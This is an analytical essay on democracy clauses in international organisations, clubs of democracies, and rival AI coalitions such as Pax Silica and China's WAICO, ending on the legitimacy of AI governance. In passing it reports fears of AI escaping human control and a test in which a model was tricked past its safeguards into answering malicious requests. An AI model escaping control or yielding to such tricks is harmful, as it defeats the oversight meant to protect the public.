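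Autocracies occasionally suspend each other. In 2011 the Arab League suspended Libya and Syria for violence against protesters, although several of the governments that voted for suspension had used force against their own protesters. Rivalry is a likely explanation, since Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, had quarrelled with many Arab leaders, and the Gulf monarchies opposed Syria's alliance with Iran. The League readmitted Syria in 2023 with the same president, Bashar al-Assad, still in power. Suspension can therefore serve purposes that have little to do with democracy, even when the stated reason is the treatment of civilians.

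Organisations can also become more democratic or more autocratic as their members change. *The Third Wave of Autocratization and International Organization Membership* (Debre and Sommerer, 2023) finds that many organisations still have democratic majorities. But organisations made up entirely of democracies are disappearing in Europe and Latin America because some of their members have become less democratic, and clubs of autocracies have returned in Southeast Asia and Southern Africa. If more democratic organisations are more likely to suspend violators, as the later data suggest, democracy clauses will become harder to use as more members start to break them.

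Governments that are becoming less democratic can also change the outcome of an organisation's votes while still broadly democratic. Meyerrose and Nooruddin (2025) describe how India has recently joined China, Russia and other autocracies in the UN General Assembly to block efforts to sanction human rights violations in Iran. An entry condition would not prevent this, because India would have met it for most of its history.

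### Membership and the power of governments

A more fundamental criticism is that democratic organisations may themselves contribute to backsliding. These organisations can help autocracies make a first transition to democracy, but Meyerrose (2026) argues in *Eroding democracy from the outside in* that handing policy decisions to them can weaken countries that are already democratic.

Presidents, prime ministers and their ministers negotiate in international organisations, so moving a decision there strengthens them relative to parliaments and courts at home. The move also leaves domestic parties with fewer policies to compete over, which can weaken them as a check on the government. The European Union may be an example. Hungarian ministers helped make EU law in Brussels, and the EU funds that supported Hungary's economy passed through the government while it was taking control of the country's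 courts.

Other evidence limits how much this theory can explain. Most of the countries that joined the EU with Hungary in 2004 transferred the same powers, but their democracies declined much less. The United States has given up far less authority to international organisations than any EU member, yet its democracy declined sharply in 2025. EU membership may make it easier for a determined government to concentrate power, but democracy can also decline without it, and the differences among the EU's newer members suggest that domestic politics matters more.

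## Groupings open only to democracies

The African Union, the European Union and the other organisations with democracy clauses run markets, courts or peacekeeping missions, and democracy is a condition of taking part. Founders of a democracy-only club instead choose states by regime type first, then look for things those states can do together. *Four Contending US Approaches to Multilateralism* (Carnegie Endowment, 2023) compares such clubs with universal bodies like the UN, concerts of great powers, and coalitions built around a single problem. It describes solidarity as a club's main virtue, while universal bodies have legitimacy and great-power concerts have capability.

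A government usually loses less by being excluded from a grouping of democracies than from an organisation with other functions. Hungary lost access to billions of euros in a dispute with the EU. Exclusion from a grouping with no market, court or large budget takes away little more than recognition as a democracy.

### The Warsaw meeting

The largest such grouping, the Community of Democracies, began at a conference in Warsaw on 26 and 27 June 2000. US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Poland's foreign minister, Bronisław Geremek, had proposed it. Piccone (2008), who worked on the project for eight years in and out of government, recalls in *Democracies* that the organisers invited governments that met basic democratic standards or seemed to be moving towards them. They hoped that weaker performers would be embarrassed into meeting the standards once they had endorsed them in public.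 Officials in the State Department's regional bureaus also lobbied hard for favoured partners such as Egypt, Algeria and Qatar.

The Community of Democracies' *Warsaw Declaration* (2000) names 106 participating governments, including those of Egypt, Qatar, Kuwait and Russia. They agreed to uphold free elections, independent courts and civilian control of the army, and to cooperate with "due respect for sovereignty and the principle of non-interference in internal affairs". They set no penalty for breaking these commitments.

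France attended but refused to endorse the text. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conference Yields a Pact to Promote Global Democracy*, Foreign Minister Hubert Védrine complained that Western countries treated democracy too much like a religion to which others had only to convert. Bransten (2000), reporting from Warsaw for Radio Free Europe, adds that Honduras followed France's example. Védrine said he feared that governments could later read the declaration as a commitment to intervene in other states. The declaration's wording gives little support to that fear, but Albright had told the conference that massive human rights violations could sometimes justify intervention. Some diplomats suspected that France mainly resented American leadership and its own absence from the organising group.

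### How governments decided the guest list

The presence of repressive governments in Warsaw drew immediate criticism. In a letter to the organisers, Human Rights Watch (2001) pointed out that none of Azerbaijan's five nationwide elections under President Heydar Aliyev had met international standards. The organising governments, known as the Convening Group, then adopted criteria based on the Warsaw principles. They also created an observer category for countries that fell short but were making progress, and agreed to review every country before each ministerial meeting. The U.S. State Department's *Countries Invited to the Second Ministerial of the Community of Democracies* (2002) shows that Azerbaijan, Egypt, Kuwait and Qatar had been reduced to observers, while Russia remained a full participant.

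For the 2007 meeting in Mali, a committee of 13 independent experts advised on invitations. They used published indices to settle the clear cases, then studied about forty borderline countries in depth. The Convening Group kept the final decision, and Piccone records, country by country, how far it followed the advice.

| State | Experts' advice for 2007 | Governments' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Do not invite | Full participant |
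| Afghanistan | Observer | Full participant |
| Russia | Do not invite | Observer |
| Egypt | Do not invite | Observer |
| Thailand | Do not invite | Not invited |
| Venezuela | Withhold invitation pending dialogue | Not invited |

Piccone says Iraq and Afghanistan were given places because the United States insisted. Thailand was excluded a year after a coup, which shows that the criteria had some effect. Two years later, the gap between the experts' advice and the decisions was wider. In a statement carried in KI Media's *International Civil Society Leaders Meet at Lisbon Ministerial of Community of Democracies* (2009), activists at the 2009 Lisbon meeting counted 28 invitations that departed from the experts' recommendations, all in the invited government's favour.

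The Convening Group also made little use of the invitations as an incentive. Russia and Algeria were known to want full places, but as far as Piccone could tell, nobody discussed with them what they would have to change. By the standards of the external incentives model, an invitation to a conference every two or three years was a small reward, and the organisers left the conditions vague for the governments most likely to respond.

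### The Community today

The Community has since become a standing coalition with a secretariat in Warsaw. Its *Governing Council* page lists 30 member states, including the United States, India, Hungary, Georgia, El Salvador and Morocco. The list omits Albania, which the Community welcomed as a new member in January 2026 (Community of Democracies, 2026).

The Governing Council can suspend a member. In June 2021 it voted to suspend Mali, the host of the 2007 meeting, after the country's second coup in a year (Community of Democracies, 2021). Backsliding has brought a milder response. The secretary-general of the Community of Democracies called El Salvador's constitutional reforms of July 2025 "a grave threat to democracy", but El Salvador is still on the published list of members.

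The Open Government Partnership, in which governments and civil society groups agree on plans for more transparent administration, has eligibility criteria and a written complaints procedure. Its steering committee suspended Georgia in October 2024 over restrictions on protest, speech and civil society, and asked the government to correct them. Georgia had sent no plan by March 2026 (Open Government Partnership, 2026), and the committee then made the suspension permanent. The partnership's *Resolution on the Participation of Georgia in OGP* (2026) requires Georgia to meet the criteria afresh and win the committee's approval to return. The committee probably found it easier to act because civil society representatives sit on it alongside governments, although Georgia is also a small country that few members needed to keep happy.

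The Community mainly issues statements, runs training and holds meetings. In the Community of Democracies' *Declaration of Panama* (2026), adopted at their June 2026 conference, members pledge to coordinate against backsliding and briefly ask for safeguards on AI, but they create no new procedure for either. The United States remained a member while leaving related bodies. The White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) orders withdrawal from the UN Democracy Fund, which the Community helped launch in 2005, and from International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports elections, but not from the Community.

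### A concert or league with real powers

Some American scholars wanted a club of democracies that could do much more. They were frustrated that a Russian or Chinese veto in the UN Security Council could prevent action against mass killing.

Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, published the most limited plan in 2004. A state that wanted to use force against a future threat would first have to make its case to the Security Council. If the Council failed to act, the state could ask a coalition of democracies to authorise the attack, which would be the coalition's only function. An impartial commission would examine afterwards whether the facts had justified the attack, and governments that had acted wrongly would face penalties. This review was meant to stop the coalition's members from approving each other's wars too easily.

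In 2006, John Ikenberry and Anne-Marie Slaughter, who led a Princeton study of American security policy, proposed a permanent Concert of Democracies. As Piccone summarises it, members would pledge not to use force against one another, hold regular free elections, guarantee rights through independent courts, and accept a responsibility to protect populations from atrocities. If governments could not reform the UN, the Concert could authorise collective action, including war, by a supermajority vote in which no member would have a veto.

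In *Democracies of the World Unite* (The American Interest, 2007), Ivo Daalder and James Lindsay gave their Concert a much wider remit. It would have a full-time secretariat, a budget and regular summits. Members would coordinate diplomacy, intelligence and military deployments, remove tariffs on each other's goods, and pool their foreign aid. The trade benefits would have given outsiders a material reason to become democratic, which the Community of Democracies never offered.

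Daalder and Lindsay thought the Community had admitted far too many countries. They wanted the Concert to admit only states where a return to autocracy was "for all practical purposes unthinkable". They counted about sixty, including the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In 2007 the OECD included Hungary and Turkey, so even this strict condition would have admitted two of the best-known cases of later backsliding. The Concert would also have needed a way to suspend members.

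### The case against a league

Senator John McCain made a League of Democracies part of his 2008 presidential campaign. That year Thomas Carothers of the Carnegie Endowment and Charles Kupchan of Georgetown University published critiques of the idea. They doubted that democracies agree on enough to act together, argued that the United States still needed help from China and Russia, and warned that other countries would see a league as an American instrument.

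Voting at the UN supports their doubts that democracies would agree. Piccone found that European and American democracies, with Japan, Australia and South Korea, often voted together on human rights, while India, South Africa, Brazil and Indonesia frequently abstained or opposed them. Many of those governments put loyalty to regional or post-colonial groupings first. Daalder and Lindsay accepted that democracies quarrel but pointed to NATO as proof that they can overcome their disagreements. NATO's founders, however, faced a common military threat, so its record is little help in predicting whether India and the United States would agree on sanctions against Myanmar.

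Daalder and Lindsay responded to concerns about excluding rivals by arguing that NATO, the EU and the OECD all work without China or Russia, and that members of a Concert could still deal with both countries elsewhere. That is a good answer for defence or trade among members, but a weaker one for problems that outsiders can cause on their own. The same essay uses climate change as an example. China would have been outside the Concert, yet Daalder and Lindsay concede that its emissions, along with those of India and other developing economies, would keep greenhouse gas concentrations rising even if rich countries made real cuts.

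The suspicion of American control had some basis in the Community's history. El Salvador, Mongolia and other close US allies joined its leadership, Washington pushed through Iraq's invitation, and the Iraq war made talk of spreading democracy sound like a justification for invasion. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, a supporter of the league, said its hidden purpose was to "kill the U.N." Ikenberry and Slaughter, in *Democracies must work in concert*, answered that their version would restrain Washington, because opposition from friendly democracies to the Iraq war would have carried more weight with American voters. But France and Germany loudly opposed that war, and it went ahead. Under a supermajority rule, the Concert would probably not have approved the invasion, but the United States would probably still have invaded.

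### The Summit for Democracy

McCain lost the election, and no government founded a league. In December 2021, President Joe Biden held an online Summit for Democracy and invited about 110 governments. The summit had no power to authorise anything. The White House described the guests as a regionally diverse group of established and newer democracies but published no threshold for an invitation.

Freedom House's scores for 2020, the latest available at the time, show how loosely the list followed any measure of democracy.

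| Invited | Score out of 100 | Not invited | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 67 | Hungary | 69 |
| Pakistan | 37 | Bolivia | 66 |
| Angola | 31 | Sri Lanka | 56 |
| Iraq | 29 | Singapore | 48 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 20 | Bangladesh | 39 |

Most of the guests were rated Free, so these are the list's worst anomalies, but no single cut-off could produce them. Carnegie Endowment (2021) found that large countries such as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan "generally received a pass" despite serious backsliding, because of their size and influence. About thirty states with fewer than a million people also received invitations. Carnegie Endowment suggested that Biden's team hoped inviting Kenya and the Philippines, which had contentious elections due in 2022, would encourage peaceful transitions. That is a reasonable use of diplomacy, but inviting governments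 for what they might do makes the list useless as a judgment of their records. Pakistan declined to attend, and the Chinese and Russian ambassadors in Washington jointly condemned the summit as a product of Cold War thinking.

Governments made hundreds of pledges, on matters from corruption to press freedom. Each government chose its own pledges and decided whether to report on them, and no common body could check the results or exclude a government that did nothing. Many pledges were too vague to verify or restated existing policy. The United States promised up to $424 million for democracy programmes, but in 2025 President Donald Trump's administration closed USAID, the agency that ran much of the country's democracy work.

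Costa Rica, the Netherlands, South Korea and Zambia joined the United States as hosts of a second summit in March 2023, partly to make the project look less American. South Korea held the third in Seoul a year later. That summit ended without a host for a fourth, and Trump did not revive the series after he returned to office in January 2025. Some smaller ventures lasted longer. The Community of Democracies' *Annual Report* (2024) describes plans for a global youth network, announced at the Costa Rican events in 2023, and the organisation's *News archive* records a regional meeting of that network in Tokyo in August 2025.

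### Powers, criteria or common interests

A lack of formal powers only partly explains this record. The Community of Democracies could have criticised the 2006 coup in Thailand without a treaty or an army, but it stayed silent. India and South Africa routinely blocked statements about individual countries, and the need for consensus made this easier. The vote to suspend Mali in 2021 suggests that a different procedure can help. But governments that objected even to critical statements were unlikely to give a group of democracies the power to authorise war.

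The Community of Democracies had no agreed criteria when it met in Warsaw in 2000, and neither did the later Summit for Democracy. Between those meetings, the Community had criteria and expert advice on how to apply them, but its governments still admitted countries that did not meet them. Better criteria would have made the favouritism easier to see, as they did in 2007 and 2009, but would not have removed the reasons for it.

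The main weakness was that members shared no interest strong enough to outweigh their other interests. India wanted good relations with its neighbours, the United States wanted recognition for the government it had installed in Iraq, and many African and Asian democracies did not want to join what looked like a Western campaign. Democracies do build strong organisations when they want the same concrete thing, such as defence in NATO or open markets in the EU. Their shared form of government made that cooperation easier, but the members in Warsaw and at Biden's summits had little else in common.

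## AI coalitions and the language of democratic values

The Community of Democracies had few benefits to offer its members or withhold from other states. A coalition that controlled the most advanced AI chips would have something almost every government wants. Since 2023, researchers and heads of AI companies have proposed that democracies develop advanced AI together, and the later proposals use access to chips as the reward for joining. Meanwhile, governments have formed their own AI groupings, whose members include hereditary monarchies and one-party states.

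### From Bengio's laboratories to Amodei's "entente"

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, made an early proposal in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2023. He feared that an AI system might escape human control, or that someone might use one to seize power. He wanted non-profit laboratories in several democracies, under multilateral oversight, to study safe AI and prepare defences against dangerous systems. Spreading the work over several countries would also limit the damage if one of them turned authoritarian.

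Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave companies a much larger role. In a *Washington Post* article of July 2024, he wrote that either the United States and its allies or authoritarian governments would shape the future of AI. He called for an American-led coalition, tighter security at AI companies, many more data centres and power plants, and clear rules on exports. He also suggested a fund to help countries build computing capacity if they accepted democratic rules for AI.

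Three months later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies, a term he took from a forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND. The democracies would secure their chip supply, develop AI quickly and slow their adversaries down by denying them chips. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to any country that supported the coalition, until even their rivals would do better to accept the offer than to compete. The physicist Max Tegmark replied that such a race would probably end with nobody in control of the technology, an objection that would apply whichever states belonged to the coalition.

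*2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. In the first, tighter controls on chips have given American models a lead of 12 to 24 months, and more countries join the American side because it is stronger. In the second, Chinese companies have nearly caught up, and authoritarian governments help set the rules and automate repression. Anthropic thinks computing power will decide which one happens. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026.

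Anthropic also argues that a close race would discourage safety measures. It says only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a good reason to worry about Chinese companies' practices, but a rule requiring every developer to test its models and publish the results would address the problem regardless of how the developer's government came to power.

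The paper alternates between "democracies" and "the US and its allies" and gives no test for which countries are democracies. This matters because several of the US's AI partners are not democracies.

### Amodei's coalition of June 2026

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives the fullest account of how a coalition of this kind would work. Its members would have these tasks:

- They would share AI chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny both to adversaries.
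- They would coordinate their rules on cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that escape control. For the United States, Amodei proposes mandatory outside testing of the largest models and a government power to block those that pose unacceptable risks.
- They would defend one another against hostile AI and make sure that they produced enough drones, cyberdefences and secure computing power.
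- They would reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards against it.
- They would spread the economic benefits of AI, for example by aligning their approval of new medicines, and cooperate if it destroyed many jobs.

The coalition would start with "ideologically aligned democracies" and later admit countries that are "less naturally aligned but prepared to meet the coalition's standards". Founding members would therefore be chosen by regime type and later members by their conduct. The requirements do not include free elections. Amodei wants the most powerful countries to be democracies, or at least wants "strong protections" against "AI-driven repression".

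An autocracy could in principle meet that condition without holding an election, but it would have to give up some of its best tools for watching opponents. In 2016, for example, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that someone, probably the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), had tried to put spyware on the phone of the human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor, whom the government later jailed. AI would make such surveillance much cheaper, so a ruler who relied on it would give up more each year by meeting the condition.

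The United States would not currently meet the standard either. Amodei's safeguards include court and legislative oversight of autonomous weapons, a ban on using them inside the country, and a ban on the government buying bulk personal data for surveillance. He acknowledges that American law still allows such purchases. If the coalition applied its safeguards only to newcomers, it would repeat the European Union's mistake of asking more of candidates than of members.

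The coalition might keep its leverage over members for longer than the EU does. A country gets most of the reward as soon as it joins the EU, but AI chips become outdated within a few years, so the coalition could deny the next generation to a member that turned to repression. This threat would weaken if China learned to make good enough chips, or if the member mattered too much as an ally or investor.

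Amodei does not say who would decide that a member had broken the rules. He envisages coordination among sovereign states, each "retaining full authority over its own affairs". In practice the US government would probably decide, because American companies design most of the chips. It could punish any other member, but the others would have no comparable way to punish the United States if it used AI against its own citizens.

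### What the companies stand to gain

OpenAI and Anthropic would both profit from much of what they recommend. Controls on chips hold back their Chinese competitors. In its May paper, Anthropic also asks Washington to stop Chinese companies from copying American models by training on their outputs, and to promote American AI abroad. In his 2024 article, Altman called for data centres and power plants that OpenAI needed for its own growth. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America could lose the AI race to China if copyright law stopped companies from training on protected works. If the government had accepted that argument, OpenAI would have saved a great deal of money on licences and lawsuits.

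Critics have long suspected that the contrast with China serves business interests. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argued in 2023 that large technology companies were using the idea of a race to resist regulation and competition law. In 2025 Nvidia, which has a clear commercial interest of its own in selling chips to China, responded to Anthropic's support for export controls by saying that America could not win in AI by manipulating regulators.

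Some of Anthropic's positions are hard to explain by a profit motive. Amodei said in February 2026 that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In his June essay, he also called for rules that could stop Anthropic from releasing its own models. A company can benefit from a policy and still be right about it, so the arguments for chip controls need to be answered on their merits.

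The companies' choice of partners is more awkward for them. In May 2025 OpenAI offered to help other countries build AI infrastructure on what it called "democratic AI rails", and its first partner was the UAE. Two months later *Wired* published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, although this would probably enrich dictators. Qatar's state investment fund joined Anthropic's next funding round. Amodei argued that a purely financial stake is less dangerous than putting powerful data centres under an autocrat's control. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on what a partner can do with the technology, and the companies' public language about democracies and autocracies does not allow for it.

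### The tests that existing groupings apply

None of the main AI groupings that governments have created tests whether a member is a democracy.

| Grouping | Who can take part | What a participant accepts | Some non-democratic participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Partners that the United States welcomes | A non-binding declaration on secure supply chains | Qatar, the UAE, Kazakhstan |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | According to its founders, any state | The founding agreement | China, Russia, Iran |
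| Council of Europe AI convention | The Council's members, the other negotiators and invited states | Binding rules on AI, human rights and democracy | Azerbaijan and Türkiye may sign |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Nothing beyond UN membership | Every autocracy in the UN |
| US-China incident channel | The two governments | Arrangements for handling AI-related incidents | China |

An older body, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, comes closer in its language, having started in 2020 with a commitment to its members' shared democratic values. But its members have included Türkiye, which Freedom House rates Not Free, and Serbia, Senegal and Brazil, which have since joined the organisation in Shanghai.

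### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed at the first summit: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The founding declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, refers to "trusted partners", fair market practices and "countries or entities of concern". It does not mention democracy, elections or human rights.

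American officials have been open about the aim. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge of the initiative, told the Hudson Institute in January 2026 that America would win the AI race, which meant making American-led systems the global default. Qatar and the UAE signed that month. Both have hereditary rulers, and Qatar abolished elections for its advisory council in 2024. Both also have cheap energy for data centres and large sums to invest.

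According to Tanner and colleagues, ten more partners joined at the second summit in June, including Kazakhstan, El Salvador and the European Union. The EU admits only democracies as members, but the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes the other participants simply as "trusted allies and partners". Canada, an established democracy, attended the first summit but has not signed the declaration. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports criticism that membership is inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and Mexico, though he thinks the initiative is well placed to succeed.

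Ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which is based on a State Department release, they agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies are those that hostile actors could steal or acquire for military, intelligence or economic advantage, and critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications. The signatories also proposed five working groups, on subjects from supply chains to security. They call themselves "aligned partners" acting "in defence of the prosperity and independence of our peoples".

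Pax Silica resembles the part of Amodei's plan about chips, but it lacks his ban on repression and his joint safety rules. At the June summit, 35 signatories issued a separate statement on AI, committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A government could therefore be a member in good standing while using AI to monitor dissidents and leaving its AI companies unregulated.

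### Choosing sides

Washington judges partners by their loyalty rather than by whether they are democracies, much as the Organization of American States judged Cuba by its alliances in 1962. The State Department's draft letter would make partners choose between the American and Chinese coalitions, and it made no exception for democracies.

Kazakhstan is the test case for whether a country can belong to both the American and Chinese AI groups. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington three weeks before the government signed the founding agreement of China's organisation. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that the country depends on both powers for technology. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. RFE/RL's *In US-China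 AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* reports signals from Washington that Kazakhstan may have to choose. In late October it still belonged to both, though it was not among the ten signatories in San Francisco.

The export licence gives the United States real power over Kazakhstan, which Washington has used to ask for distance from China, though it could have asked for freer elections or limits on surveillance. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer supports Pax Silica's work on supply chains but doubts that forcing countries to choose sides is wise. Many governments already fear depending too much on the United States, and they cannot be sure that President Trump's policies will last.

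China has criticised the San Francisco Declaration as exclusive and ideological. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, repeats the Foreign Ministry's view that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form exclusive blocs. The complaint about blocs is accurate, but the one about ideology fits Anthropic's papers better than it fits Pax Silica, whose members range from Norway to Qatar and agree mainly on reducing their dependence on China.

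### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, when a Foreign Ministry official said that any willing government could join, as Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports. Twenty-nine governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They promised to follow the purposes of the UN Charter and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

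WAICO has a decision-making council of members and a secretariat in Shanghai. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European standards project in China, lists the organisation's priorities as training and technology for developing countries, matching AI suppliers with users, and supporting the UN's work. It also lists 37 members as of August. Most are autocracies, but they also include Brazil, South Africa and Lesotho, which Freedom House rates Free. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the AI evaluation network that includes the United States and Britain.

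The list includes Sudan, Venezuela, Russia and Nicaragua, which have been shut out of organisations with democratic standards or have left them under pressure. WAICO gives their governments a place where nobody will raise their democratic record, since it promises to respect national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity". An autocrat can use these values to deflect criticism as easily as an American official can use talk of democracy to justify a trade bloc.

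Brazil and South Africa's reasons for joining WAICO are less political. Poorer countries want cheap models, training and some influence over the rules, and China offers all three. An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) said that China presents itself as speaking for developing countries that are being left behind. Membership is therefore weak evidence that a government prefers China's political system, just as Qatar's signature in San Francisco is weak evidence of an interest in democracy.

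Open membership does not guarantee equal influence. Most members have little AI industry of their own, and SESEC asks whether they will end up adopting standards that China has written. This may not be clear for years, because the organisation is still getting started. In November China became the first of the then 38 members to approve the founding agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

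### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only one of these instruments that sets binding rules to protect democracy. It places conditions on conduct, requiring governments that ratify it to protect human rights when public authorities use AI and to try to prevent anyone from using AI to undermine elections, independent courts or the separation of powers. The convention does not cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, a purpose many autocracies claim for surveillance of their opponents.

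All 46 members of the Council may sign the convention, including Azerbaijan and Türkiye. The EU and the 11 other states that helped negotiate it may also sign, among them the United States, Japan and the Holy See, which is ruled by an elected absolute monarch. Once the convention is in force, any other state will need an invitation from the Council's Committee of Ministers and the agreement of every party with a seat on that committee. Those parties could use this veto to keep autocracies out, but the convention does not require them to.

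Georgia signed the treaty on AI and democracy on the first day. A month later the Open Government Partnership suspended Georgia, and in the summer of 2026 the country joined WAICO. Signing had not obliged its government to carry out the treaty, because a state does not have to do so before ratifying it.

### The UN dialogue

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, does not sort its participants by how democratic they are. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it, although Estonia is a far freer country. The dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot bind anyone. Tanner and colleagues note that in the written consultations, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The UN has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

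### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have also dealt with each other directly, agreeing after a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

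President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, four days after the San Francisco Declaration. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This is Bessent's account rather than a joint text, and the scope of the agreement is uncertain. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major military actions". The first wording would prevent the two armies from letting a drone choose its own target, while the second might restrict only the decision to launch a large operation. Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, had reached a more limited understanding with Xi in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear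 weapons.

The United States has negotiated with China while competing with it. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. In May, Anthropic had called for closing that loophole and predicted that China would be more willing to discuss safety if the United States had a large lead. The Shenzhen agreement is consistent with that prediction but does little to confirm it, because the incident channel came before the new restrictions and both governments have reasons to fear an accident whatever the size of the gap between them.

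## Whether democratic membership makes an AI regime legitimate

An AI coalition like the one Amodei proposes would affect many countries outside it. Suppose it required developers to submit their largest models for testing and denied advanced chips to any country whose companies refused. A government outside the coalition could fairly ask what gives the members the right to set that condition. The usual answer is that the members represent their voters, unlike an autocrat, who represents only the regime.

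### The right to rule and belief in that right

"Legitimate" can mean that an institution has the right to rule or that people widely believe it does, a distinction Buchanan and Keohane (2006) draw in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. By ruling they mean making rules and attaching penalties to breaking them or benefits to following them. People have a moral reason to obey an institution that has the right to rule, whatever they think of a particular rule. If an AI body had this right, a company would have a moral reason to delay a release when the body ordered it to, even if its own engineers thought the model was safe. If the company obeyed only because it feared losing its chips, its obedience would show that the body had power, but not that it had the right to rule.

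An opinion poll can show whether people consider an institution legitimate, but not whether they are right. The public might trust an AI body that lets its most powerful members break the rules, or distrust a careful one because of a false rumour. Public belief still matters in practice, because elected governments find it hard to keep supporting an institution that their voters reject.

Buchanan and Keohane also set a lower standard for legitimacy than for justice. Governments disagree about what justice requires, so if each supported only institutions it considered fully just, they would rarely cooperate. An institution can therefore deserve support while its critics press for reform.

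### The argument from democratic consent

The case for basing an AI regime on democracies has four steps:

1. A government's consent carries its people's authority only if they can choose and remove that government.
2. People living under autocracies cannot do this.
3. An autocracy's consent therefore gives an international body no authority from its people.
4. A body that rests on the consent of democracies therefore has a better claim to rule than one that counts all governments alike.

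The international lawyer Thomas Franck gave the first step some legal support in 1992, when he argued that democracy was becoming a right that international bodies would protect. He counted more than 110 governments that by late 1991 had legally committed themselves to multiparty elections with a secret ballot and votes for all adults. Marks, in *What has become of the emerging right to democratic governance?*, identifies Haiti, where the army overthrew an elected president in 1991, as one inspiration for the thesis. But a government can make this commitment without holding fair elections, as many of today's autocracies have. Franck's right is also one that people hold against their own rulers, so it does not by itself give a group of democracies authority over anyone else.

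Buchanan and Keohane argue that many governments are undemocratic and systematically violate human rights, and so have no legitimacy to pass on to an international institution. One reply is that requiring every state's consent protects weak countries from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane answer that this would give tyrannies a veto, and that weak states usually have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than inside them.

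Their own standard includes a strong presumption that an institution is illegitimate unless it has the ongoing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. Not every democracy has to consent. Switzerland stayed out of the United Nations until 2002 without making the UN illegitimate, and a democracy fighting an unjust war could not make an institution illegitimate by refusing to let it restrain that war. By the same reasoning, a democracy that refused to regulate a reckless AI company could not make an AI safety body illegitimate by staying out.

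The fourth step does not follow from the other three, because a universal body can also have the consent of every democracy. If an autocracy's signature carries no authority, adding it does not make the treaty less legitimate. Universal membership becomes a problem when governments vote. V-Dem counts slightly more autocracies than democracies, so if each government had one vote, the autocracies could impose rules that no elected government had accepted. This is a good reason to deny autocracies control of the decisions, but it does not show that they should be excluded.

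### Limits of an elected government's consent

Even when a government is elected, a long chain of delegation separates its voters from the decisions of an AI body. Voters elect a parliament, the parliament supports a government, and a minister appoints an official. The official then agrees with foreign counterparts on how much computing power a model may use before its developer must have it tested. Few voters will hear of that threshold. Buchanan and Keohane argue that when the chain is this long, the influence of the popular will can become "merely nominal", which is one reason they consider democratic consent insufficient.

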